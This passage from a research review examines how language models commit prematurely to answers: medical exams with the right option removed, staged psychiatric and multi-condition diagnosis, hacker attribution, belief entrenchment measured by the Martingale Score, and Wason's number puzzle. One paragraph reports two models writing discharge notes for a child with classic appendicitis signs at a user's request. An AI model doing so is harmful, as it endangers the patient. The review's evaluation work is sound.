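People taking an exam expect one of the options to be right, and they are usually asked for the best one. If someone deletes the most likely diagnosis from a list, one of the remaining diagnoses is still the most likely of those listed, and a model that picks it may be treating the question as a request for the best available option. The instructions did permit abstention, but that is a weak signal when the rest of the format calls for choosing an option. Handler and colleagues also used different questions for the altered and unaltered halves, so they can't tell whether a model that picked a wrong option would have picked the right one if it had been listed.

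Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, largely avoid both problems by using mathematics, where a wrong number isn't a second-best answer. They gave each model the original ten-option questions several times, then deleted the right option and looked only at questions the model had answered correctly every time. Their main instructions told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10 percent of these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19 percent, and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano on 46 percent.

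Wording made a large difference. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 9 percent of the time under those instructions, but 31 percent when they mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers. The size of the penalty hardly mattered. With four points for a right answer and one point off for a wrong one, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20 percent. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to 33 percent, yet GPT-5-mini still picked a wrong option about 13 percent of the time. That rate would probably have changed more if the model's choices on these questions had depended on the expected score.

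How a model can say "none" matters too. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, removed the answers to some reading-comprehension questions and presented them in two formats. In one, several questions shared a pool of options and the instructions permitted "none". In the other, each question stood alone with "none of these" printed among its options. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70 percent of the unanswerable questions in the first format and 24 percent in the second. However, it also declined 16 percent of the answerable questions in the second format, up from 5 percent. (The formats differ in more than the printed option, so it may not deserve all the credit.)

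In medicine, multiple choice sometimes raises accuracy and sometimes lowers it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models on how urgently patients needed care. The models were right 84 percent of the time when they had to give a letter and 79 percent when they responded to the same descriptions in free text. But *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) cites an emergency asthma case in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were always right in free text but right at most 24 percent of the time when forced to choose a letter. Two Claude models did not show this drop.

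So the 70 percent average partly reflects how the exam was designed. It would probably fall if every question carried a clear warning that the answer might be missing. It would not fall to zero, because models sometimes pick a wrong option despite the warning, even on problems they can reliably solve. Models may also make this mistake more often in medicine than in mathematics. When Kim and Jung gave GPT-5-mini questions from many subjects, it picked a wrong option on 42 percent of those it had reliably solved, compared with 13 percent in mathematics, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

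### One model, worst and best

Handler and colleagues answer the format objection by pointing to their open-ended tests, where models also committed too readily. This answer depends on the open-ended tests measuring the same thing as the exams, which is doubtful because Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of premature closure on both exams and the lowest on the adversarial questions.

The five models rank in the same order on the two exams. Between MedQA and the adversarial questions, the rank correlation is −0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Opus accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, and without it the correlation is 0.8. What the open-ended tests counted as premature closure suggests that the tests measure different traits, but five models are too few to rule out that Opus is just an exception.

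The adversarial test consists of 191 queries that physicians wrote to draw a model into unsafe advice. In one, a five-year-old has had pain in the lower right abdomen for three days, with fever, nausea and other classic signs of appendicitis. The user tells the model to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, and their responses sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Those responses are a serious failure but not a case of premature commitment to a hypothesis, because the model found the right explanation and then followed a dangerous instruction.

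Handler and colleagues tested models on 861 health conversations from HealthBench, and the models gave inappropriate answers to 30 percent of them on average. In 250 of these conversations, the patient had supplied enough information, so a direct answer could not count as premature. The rate among the other 611 was about 42 percent. It was highest, at 81 percent, where the patient had left out important context and nothing seemed urgent, and it was 19 percent where the missing information might have pointed to an emergency.

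In the low-risk cases, any direct answer counted as premature closure if the model didn't try to get more information. Handler and colleagues give the example of a patient with recurrent hand tremors. Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave some interim advice and recommended seeing a doctor. This answer scored badly and may be unhelpful, but listing possible causes is nearly the opposite of settling on one.

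The exam results need no judge, but scoring the open-ended answers adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.4 judged those answers for the main results, including its own, and it scored best on HealthBench. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well, but *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that a model's apparent safety changes when the judge comes from the same company or when people do the rating.

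The exam ranking also reversed when a human judged the models. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026) had 18 models play the doctor in ten consultations about stroke and related conditions. A neurosurgeon played the patient and scored the models. Only Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met the safety threshold, an overall score of at least 80 percent with no life-threatening mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on Handler and colleagues' exams, got less than half the points for questioning the patient and proposed the wrong dose of a clot-dissolving drug. There were only ten cases, and the neurosurgeon knew which model was answering. Still, the ability to reject bad exam options appears to be a poor guide to choosing a model for stroke care.

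### Being sure and answering anyway

A model that picks a wrong option may be confident in it, or may have low confidence and answer anyway. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, use premature closure to separate these cases. High confidence in an incorrect diagnosis is a failure of calibration in the ordinary sense. Failing to recognize that it would be better to ask or abstain is a failure to judge what to do. Hu and colleagues note that the two need not occur together, since a model can express low confidence and still answer "because its decision policy favors responsiveness".

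Such a policy can be wrong even when the model's confidence is accurate. If a wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither, a diagnosis is worth giving only above a probability of 0.9. A model that gives a diagnosis with a stated confidence of 0.6, when the evidence supports 0.6, is well calibrated but needs a higher threshold for answering. A model whose stated confidence is 0.95 when the evidence supports 0.6 would still do harm with the right threshold, because it would still give the diagnosis.

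Handler and colleagues asked the models for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, which could have helped to distinguish false confidence from a policy of answering even when unsure, but their results cover only whether the models answered. The safety prompt supplied no medical knowledge and mainly changed how sure a model had to be before answering, and it removed about a third of the wrong choices. This suggests, indirectly, that the policy caused that third. The rest could be due to false confidence or a failure to follow the prompt.

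More direct evidence of false confidence comes from outside medicine. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about videos, with and without the right answer among the options. The models were nearly as confident in their choice when the right answer was missing as when it was available. When it was missing, they gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero.

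### Diagnosing before the evidence is in

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, which tests whether a model stops looking for evidence too early. Tests that show all the evidence at once can't measure this. Safe-Psych consists of 1,048 anonymized notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, each divided into three to five parts. The model first sees the patient's symptoms on arrival, and later parts may cover psychiatric history, examinations and other illnesses. The model gets the next part each time it asks for more information, and the case ends when it makes a diagnosis.

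Two psychiatrists read every note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, from which part onwards. They agreed on whether a note supported a diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and a third psychiatrist settled the rest. Any diagnosis before the chosen part counts as premature. The psychiatrists read the whole note before choosing, which probably made the early parts seem more informative than they would to someone who hadn't read the rest, so the standard is lenient.

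When Presacan and colleagues simply asked for a diagnosis at each stage, the great majority of diagnoses came too early. When the psychiatrists wanted more information than the first part of a case gave, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for it over half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10 percent of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the problem. The researchers told the models to provide a diagnosis, though they mentioned that more information might follow, and a careful psychiatrist would also name the leading hypothesis if asked. They also counted "most likely" and "provisional" diagnoses as commitments unless the model asked for something specific.

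Stopping early seems to have made the models less accurate. On the same cases, they were clearly more accurate when they received the full note at once than when they could stop early. The early diagnoses were also less accurate than the timely ones, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that tends to answer at the first stage will be on time mainly in cases where the first part of the note is enough, and those may be easier.

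Presacan and colleagues also gave the models full notes and allowed them to abstain. Most models gave a diagnosis in more than 60 percent of the cases where the psychiatrists thought even the full note was insufficient. The table shows how often each of the four models that were run five times abstained.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient (%) | Abstained when evidence was sufficient (%) | Difference (points) |
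|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.9 | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 76.0 | 58.3 | 17.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 31.1 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Med42 8B | 8.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Mistral are nearly equal in how well they tell insufficient evidence from sufficient evidence, as roughly measured by the difference between each model's abstention rates on the two kinds of note. GPT-5.4 looks reckless and Mistral cautious mostly because Mistral abstains more readily overall. Only about a tenth of the notes had insufficient evidence, so the exact figures are uncertain, but none of the four models could tell the two kinds apart well.

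In the staged version, instructing the models to ask for more information or abstain made premature diagnoses much rarer, but the models then failed to diagnose many patients whose notes were sufficient. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer didn't solve the problem either. It diagnosed 24 percent of cases with insufficient notes when it used no reasoning, 19 percent with a little and 23 percent with a lot.

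### When several diagnoses are true

A patient can have both asthma and pneumonia, so evidence for one is no reason to drop the other. Each condition needs its own probability, and both probabilities can be close to 1. This differs from the discussion so far, which treated other diagnoses as rivals, and from the website example, which assumed exactly one cause.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated patients with one to four conditions. Each model could ask up to twenty questions and then had to name every condition from a list of candidates. It was told that there might be more than one. None of the six models found the exact set in more than 10 percent of consultations. On patients from a collection of synthetic records, one of the study's two sources, GPT-5.6 succeeded 27 percent of the time when there was one condition, 6 percent when there were two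 and almost never when there were more. Even when given the complete record of a patient with two conditions, it succeeded only 10 percent of the time. A simple statistical classifier trained on such records recovered at least 79 percent of the sets, so the records usually contained enough information to identify every condition.

To see how the second condition gets missed, Kesmen and colleagues created 195 patients with two equally severe conditions and ran each consultation twice, opening once with symptoms of one condition and once with symptoms of the other. GPT-5.6 named the condition behind the opening symptoms 65 percent of the time and the other one 32 percent of the time. The patients were the same, so the order of the evidence must have caused the difference. This is anchoring, and here it means missing a second correct diagnosis rather than rejecting a competing one.

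More questions didn't fix it. GPT-5.6 typically stopped after seven, and when the researchers made it continue to twenty, it mostly added wrong diagnoses.

Kesmen and colleagues suggest that such a model behaves as if only one diagnosis could be true. In that case, they argue, the probabilities of all diagnoses must sum to one, so one diagnosis can become more probable only if others become less probable. A model that gives asthma 0.95 and then finds evidence that raises pneumonia to 0.6 has to cut asthma to 0.4 or less, even if no evidence counts against asthma. The model would also have little reason to ask more questions. With 49 candidate diagnoses and 0.99 on one of them, the expected information from any yes-or-no question is at most 0.14 bits, compared with one bit for an evenly balanced question.

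They tested the first consequence on patients who were alike except that some had a second respiratory disease. With the full record, adding the second disease made GPT-5.6 miss the first in 8.3 percent more cases. Overlapping symptoms caused a loss of only 3.6 points in a classifier that judged each disease separately. GPT-5.6's extra loss fits the theory, but with the full record it is too small to rule out chance. The extra loss was clearer when GPT-5.6 saw a shorter list of well-chosen findings.

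However, GPT-5.6 also named two or more conditions in 42 percent of the consultations with patients in this group who had only one. A general tendency to name only one condition therefore doesn't explain why it misses the second disease.

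## Naming an attacker as evidence arrives in stages

After a computer break-in, security analysts try to infer which hacking group was responsible from the malware, the targets and the group's known habits. The evidence usually arrives over time, so the task also shows whether a model revises its answer. When diagnosing a patient, GPT-5.6 gave too much weight to the opening symptoms, but its own questions determined what it learned next. If every model gets the same evidence in the same order, poor questions can't explain a failure to revise.

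*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in its collection of 27 abduction datasets. The test is adapted from a benchmark in *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) that was built from public reports on real hacking groups. Each case has 15 to 25 items of evidence, including the group's profile and motivation, the techniques it used and documented incidents. The model receives the evidence over four to six turns, usually four items per turn, and names one group after each turn. It can see all earlier evidence and its own earlier answers, but it can't ask for more evidence or end the case early.

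Eight models each worked through 50 cases. In 78.5 percent of these 400 episodes, the model named the same attacker at every turn. The table compares the first attacker named with the last, using counts calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Last name right | Last name wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First name right | 72 | 2 |
| First name wrong | 7 | 319 |

The models named the correct attacker in 74 episodes after the first turn and in 79 at the end. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, going from 40 to 44 percent, and GPT-5.6-Luna went from 24 to 30 percent. The other six did not improve. In 314 episodes, the model never changed its answer, and at most 72 of those answers can have been right. The model therefore repeated the same wrong name in at least 242 episodes.

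Salimi and colleagues conclude that models "anchor on the explanation formed from the first evidence". They may be right, but naming the same attacker throughout can also be reasonable.

### When keeping the same name is reasonable

The models had to give one name and had no way to say how sure they were. A careful analyst in that position would keep naming the same suspect as long as that suspect remained the most likely, even if the probability rose from 0.3 to 0.9 or fell from 0.6 to 0.35. A model that repeats a name may therefore have changed its confidence a lot.

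The first name the models gave was right less than a fifth of the time, so the first few items of evidence were not enough to justify naming an attacker, although a group's profile and motivation might narrow the field a great deal.

The low accuracy also makes the lack of revision harder to justify. If the leading suspect has a probability of 0.90 and the nearest rival has 0.05, new evidence must be more than 18 times as likely under the rival to change the leader. If the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.15, 1.4 times is enough. A well-calibrated model that is right about a fifth of the time should usually be closer to the second case. If the eleven or more remaining items of evidence are informative, it should change its answer fairly often.

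Evidence about an attacker's techniques may not help a model identify the attacker. Many groups send phishing emails, so learning that the attacker did so does little to narrow the list of suspects. Other techniques may be distinctive, but only to someone who knows which groups use them. A model without that knowledge has no basis for changing its first guess, even a poor one.

Some evidence supports this second defence. Alam and colleagues gave models the whole description at once, so they had no earlier answer to stick to. GPT-5 named the right group in 39 percent of 100 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31 percent. Gemini-3.8-Flash, which received its evidence in stages, did no worse. The cases and the form of the evidence differ too much for a close comparison, but missing knowledge probably explains much of the low accuracy.

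Two further experiments would help to separate ignorance from anchoring. Researchers could show a model the complete evidence without its earlier answers. If it then named a different group, the earlier answers would be the cause. Researchers could also repeat the first turn many times. If the model named different groups on different runs but stuck with its first answer each time, it would be following that answer rather than the evidence. Salimi and colleagues ran each episode only once, so their data can't show this.

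The researchers also asked for direct answers and turned off the models' built-in reasoning, except in Gemini-3.8-Flash, where they set it to the minimum. The results therefore describe quick judgments, and a model that could think between turns might revise more. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, decided whether each name was right, which required recognizing hacking groups' many aliases (Sednit and APT28 are the same group). The researchers checked samples of its verdicts but did not measure its accuracy systematically.

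Revising more often wouldn't necessarily help either. Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 48 percent of its episodes and never ended up with the right group.

### The same facts in one message or several

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving models information in stages with giving it all at once. They split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, database queries and arithmetic into short pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The user's first message asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready for the snowball fight.

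These tasks can lead a model to commit early in a similar way, although they aren't abduction. A model given only Jay's speed and his target might answer three hours. When the melting is added, it has to drop that answer and calculate that he needs five.

The 15 models lost an average of 39 percent of their score when the information came in pieces. When the same pieces came as a list in a single message, the models kept 95 percent of their score, so the rewording can't explain much of the loss. In a follow-up on four of the tasks, the researchers tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had said.

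| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with every message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, just as the single list does, and the model gets another attempt. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list alone. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers.

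Laban and Hayashi also looked at when models first attempted a full answer to the programming and arithmetic problems. The average score was 31 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models did better when they waited, even though an early attempt leaves more chances to try again.

However, nobody assigned the timing at random, and models may answer early when they misunderstand a problem. There may also be a measurement artefact, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place, every correct first attempt would count as late.

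Correct programs were 27 percent longer after a staged conversation than after a complete instruction, which fits the idea that models build on an old answer when they should start again. With staged information, a model's better and worse runs on the same instruction also differed by about 50 points. The attribution test ran each case only once, so it couldn't detect this kind of instability.

The models in this study date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the study shows that a model can have all the information and the ability to use it, and still do worse because of what came earlier in the conversation. This makes it less likely that ignorance alone explains the repeated names in the attribution test.

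### Recognizing an explanation and thinking of it

A model might also keep a wrong name because it fails to generate the right one. Salimi and colleagues found that models are much better at choosing between two explanations than at writing their own. On ART, a dataset of short everyday stories, the average score was 84.5 percent for choosing and 38.2 percent for writing. On e-CARE, a dataset about cause and effect, the figures were 82.8 and 47.5 percent.

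Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Someone who guesses between two options is right half the time. If models guess whenever they don't know, a score of 84.5 percent means they knew the answer about 69 percent of the time, and the corresponding figure for e-CARE is about 66 percent. After this correction, gaps of roughly 31 and 18 points remain. The written answers also had to match a reference explanation, so a different but equally sensible explanation would count as wrong. Under the judge's instructions, answers that hedged without committing got no credit.

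The remaining gap still matters for attribution, where the models had no list of suspects and may never have considered the right group. Giving them a list of all 39 groups in the cases would show how many errors happened for that reason.

A model's written reasoning might show whether it considered the correct explanation. Salimi and colleagues studied this in three models on other tasks, where all the evidence was available at the start. A judge model split each chain of thought into steps and marked those that discussed the correct explanation. The marked steps made up 36 percent of all steps when the final answer was right and 16 percent when it was wrong.

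That does not by itself show that models fail because they drop the right hypothesis. When the final answer is right, the correct explanation is also the one the model ends up defending, so it comes up more often. The researchers acknowledge that the measure therefore partly restates whether the answer was correct. The same problem affects the largest difference they found, which was in the share of steps that brought the reasoning closer to the correct answer (72 percent in successful reasoning and 19 percent in unsuccessful reasoning). The differences that the judge could measure without knowing the correct answer were smaller. Successful reasoning used 72 percent of the available observations, compared with 61 percent for unsuccessful reasoning, and compared the candidates more thoroughly.

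The timing did not differ at all. The model's eventual answer first came up about halfway through the reasoning, on average, whether it was right or wrong. If early commitment were the main cause of mistakes, one would expect wrong answers to appear earlier. (The measure records when the model first considers an answer, which may be well before it settles on it.)

GPT-5.6-Luna's attempts at one detective story show how a model can defend its first choice of suspect. In the story, somebody has stolen a signed book, and a note turns up tucked into chapter 16. In one attempt, the model connected the note to Rusty, who knew that the chapter was important, and then read his sadness and the book's later return as further signs of his guilt. In another, it correctly blamed Uncle Ezra, who controlled the hiding place and loved practical jokes. Most of the facts fitted either explanation once the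 model had chosen a suspect.

A model can also consider the right suspect and still give the wrong answer. In a murder mystery, the same model described the killer, Justin Tanner, as "a likely suspect" but then named a different man. A model's written reasoning may be a poor record of how it reaches its answer.

### Changes of mind that can be predicted

Asking for probabilities would reveal more than asking for names. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that uses probabilities and doesn't require knowing the right answer. The test relies on Bayes' rule, which implies that people who update correctly can't predict which way their own beliefs will move, because anyone who expects to become more confident should already be more confident now.

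The engineer with the failing website gave the faulty release a probability of 0.71 before withdrawing it. There was a 0.78 chance that the failures would stop, which would raise this probability to 0.83, and a 0.22 chance that they would continue, which would lower it to 0.32. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 0.71, apart from rounding. The engineer knows that the belief will change but can't expect it to change in a particular direction. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If b is the starting belief and Δb is the change in it, then for every starting value p:

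E[ Δb | b = p ] = 0

To test this, the researchers collect a model's starting and later beliefs on many questions and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. Writing b̄ for the average starting belief and Δb̄ for the average change, it is:

β₁ = sum of (b − b̄) × (Δb − Δb̄) / sum of (b − b̄)²

Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and ends with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, 0 and +0.1, which average zero. The starting beliefs differ from their average by −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Multiplying each change by the matching difference and adding the results gives 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. Squaring the differences and adding them gives 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The slope is 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. It is positive because the belief that started high rose and the one that started low fell, a pattern He and colleagues call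 belief entrenchment.

The study tested six models on forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for paper acceptance.

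These numbers are for a single step of reasoning, so the shifts can compound over several steps. If beliefs move away from 0.5 with a slope of 0.037 at each step, a belief of 0.7 becomes about 0.79 after ten steps, without any new outside evidence.

Debate worked better than solitary reasoning on forecasts. When a model argued with a copy of itself, 12 of the 18 forecasting scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Telling a model to be critical of its own opinion made little difference overall. DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, showed clearly less entrenchment than the other models. This is only weak evidence against the idea that such training makes models cling to their first view, because R1 is a single model and differs from the others in many other ways.

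The Martingale Score can't detect stubbornness in a model that never changes its beliefs, because all the changes are zero and so the score is zero. The models in the attribution test would have passed if they had kept the same probabilities as well as the same names.

### Could timid first estimates explain the slope?

A positive score means that something is wrong with the beliefs, but the fault could lie in the first estimate or in the reasoning that follows. Suppose that events a model first rates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 happen 10, 50 and 90 percent of the time. The estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 were too close to 0.5. Moving to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 corrects them perfectly, but the slope is still 0.33.

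Accuracy can distinguish the two cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The move improves the expected score from 0.150 to 0.143 if the first estimates were underconfident, as above, but worsens it from 0.190 to 0.197 if they were already right.

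He et al. found that setups with larger absolute Martingale Scores made worse forecasts. Where the score was about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always predicting 0.5. This is evidence against timidity as the whole explanation. However, the comparison is between different setups, so it doesn't show that reasoning made any particular model's forecasts worse. On average, beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth during reasoning, as one would expect if the first estimates had been too cautious.

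The way the researchers measured beliefs adds to the doubt. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, supplied every probability, including the first, which it gave before reading any of the reasoning. It was supposed to give its own independent assessment. The first probability may therefore reflect the judge's caution when it had seen only the question, and the later ones may reflect how much the other model's argument persuaded it. Other judges and two human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o's numbers, but they could all have been cautious at the start.

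One result suggests the judge and the model sometimes started from different views. The researchers told models to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced strong entrenchment, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 had clearly negative scores on the conference papers (−0.09 and −0.15). A judge that initially disagreed with the model and was then persuaded would produce this pattern.

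Random error in the first estimate probably doesn't explain the positive scores. If the judge happens to write 0.9 when it would usually write 0.8, its next number will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope down. So noise would hide entrenchment more often than create it. The scores probably reflect a real effect, but it may be a mixture of overly cautious first estimates and one-sided reasoning. Checking how often events given a first estimate of 0.8 actually happen would help separate the two.

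Developers could also train models to update better. He and colleagues cite Linlu Qiu and colleagues' *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2025), which found that models learning a user's preferences over several rounds did not update as Bayes' rule requires. To fix this, Qiu and colleagues trained models to mimic the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner is unsure when the evidence is thin, so a model that imitates it should learn to stay unsure too. Rewarding the right final answer teaches this less directly, if at all.

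The ideal predictions are hard to obtain. He et al. say that attempts to make models more Bayesian tend to need extra components, such as an explicit network of probabilities, which limit their practical use. In a hacking case, somebody would first have to estimate how likely each group is to use each technique.

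## Finding a hidden number rule by testing guesses

Every model in the attribution test received the same evidence, so the test couldn't show whether a model would look for evidence against its own answer. Psychologists have studied this in people since 1960 with a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

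The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students thought of something narrower, such as "rising by two". A student with that guess might try 8-10-12 and hear that it fits. Those numbers fit both rules, so the answer leaves "rising by two" exactly as probable as before relative to "rising", though it does eliminate some other rules, such as one student's guess that the numbers had to add up to twelve. A student who kept trying sequences like 20-22-24 and 100-102-104 would never discover the mistake. A single test of 1-2-3 would refute "rising by two", because those numbers fit the actual rule but don't rise by two.

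A test is positive if the example fits the current guess, and negative if it doesn't. Negative tests can also be uninformative. For example, the answer to 6-4-2 is "no" under both rules.

Only six of the 29 students got the rule right the first time they announced one. On average, those six had tried eight sets of numbers, while the 22 who got it wrong had tried fewer than four, mostly sets that fitted the reasons they had written down. After students learned that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it in more than half the cases. One student announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. When that failed, she announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gave the third, which is the same rule in different words.

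### When a positive test can refute a guess

Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that supports a belief rather than challenges it. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that Wason's puzzle is a special case. Positive tests cannot refute the guess there because the true rule is broader than the guess, but they are the only tests that can refute it when the true rule is narrower. The table shows what happens to the guess "rising by two" under different true rules.

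| True rule | Positive test that refutes the guess | Negative test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | None | 1-2-3 |
| Three even numbers | 1-3-5 | 4-6-2 |
| Consecutive even numbers, rising | 1-3-5 | None |
| Rising by two | None | None |

Someone solving the puzzle doesn't know which row applies, but may have a rough idea of how common the property is. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's hypothesis about who has it also picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. Examining someone the hypothesis picks out has a 40 percent chance of revealing a mistake. Examining someone it doesn't pick out has a chance of only 4.4 percent, because the 40 missed patients are spread among 900 people. In general, if the hypothesis covers the same share p of cases as the truth:

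chance that a positive test refutes it / chance that a negative test refutes it = (1 − p) / p

So positive tests are more likely to expose a mistake when the property is present in less than half of cases. Klayman and Ha think this is usually the case in real life, which makes positive testing a sensible habit. It fails in Wason's puzzle because "rising by two" covers far fewer sets than "rising". The best test is the one most likely to prove the guess wrong, whether positive or negative.

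### Language models on the number puzzle

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned the puzzle into a test for language models. Each starting set of numbers fits at least four rules, including the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". The test has 80 episodes of 45 rounds each. In each round, the model states its current guess, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit the hidden rule. It isn't told whether the guess itself is right, and it succeeds if any of its guesses is correct.

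The researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the current guess by the number that fitted it, counting up to the first correct guess if there was one. A ratio of 0.25 means one negative test for every four positive ones. To classify the tests, they had a model translate each guess into a short program and then ran the program on the proposed numbers. (Wason calculated a similar ratio, but he compared each reason with all of a student's later sets as well, so his figures aren't comparable.)

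The study counts eleven models, but three Qwen3 models appear twice, with and without reasoning before each response. Under the ordinary instructions, success rates ranged from 6 percent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every ratio was below 1, so all the models favoured positive tests. GPT-4o found the rule in 11 percent of episodes, always on its first guess. In the other episodes, it failed to find the rule in 45 rounds of testing. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

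Setups with a higher ratio tended to find more rules, both with and without reasoning. But the ratio is an imperfect measure of how well a model tests its guesses. For example, one of the hidden rules is "all end with 1". A model that guesses "all odd" and then tries 3-5-7 will learn that its guess is wrong, yet this test still counts as confirmation-seeking in the ratio. The study also can't show whether a model would stop too early, because every episode runs for the full 45 rounds.

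### Why reasoning helped

Letting the Qwen3 models reason first raised their success rate, even though they then ran a smaller share of negative tests. For Qwen3-32B, success rose from 33 to 41 percent while the negative-test ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The table separates the rules each model found with its first guess, before any testing, from those it found later.

| Model | Reasoning | Found with first guess (of 80) | Found after testing (of 80) | Ratio of negative to positive tests |
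|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 1 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 14 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 10 | 17 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 18 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 12 | 21 | 0.14 |

The two larger models were less likely to start with the right guess when they reasoned. Their whole gain came after testing started, and it didn't come from running more negative tests. The most likely explanation is that they made better use of the answers, particularly by generating better rules to try next. They may also have chosen better positive tests. With several candidate rules, a model can pick numbers that fit its stated guess but distinguish between the others, and the ratio doesn't measure this.

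The ratios without reasoning may also make the models look better than they are, because a model that answers immediately, in about seven tokens, may mistakenly propose numbers that don't fit its own guess.

The same trained network runs in both modes, so the comparison measures only the effect of writing out the reasoning. The lower ratios are therefore not evidence that reasoning training makes models stick to their guesses.

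A smaller experiment supports the idea that much of the difficulty is in thinking of the right rule. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of possible rules and told them all were equally likely. The models succeeded 69 to 79 percent of the time with only four tests, though a list also makes lucky guesses easier. A prompt that encouraged negative tests roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models but raised their success rate by at most two percentage points.

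### Two remedies from psychology

That prompt, Think-in-Opposites, tells the model to pick a feature of the example it has seen, imagine three numbers that are opposite in that respect, and test them. If the example is rising, the model might try falling numbers. The idea comes from research on people. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) found that a short training session helped more people discover Wason's rule, and discover it sooner. In a later experiment, *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (2025), the technique nearly doubled the success rate without making people test more sets.

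The other prompt, Dual-Goal, asks for two rules, one for "DAX" sets and one for "MED" sets, which are all the sets that aren't DAX. *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task* (Gale and Ball, 2006) reports that this raises people's success rate from about 20 percent to over 60. It may work because people can keep looking for examples that fit a rule. An example they expect to be MED is also a negative test of their DAX rule.

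For the six models that reasoned before responding, average success rose from 42 percent to 56 percent across the two prompts, and the ratios rose too. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 19 to 25 percent, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13 percent.

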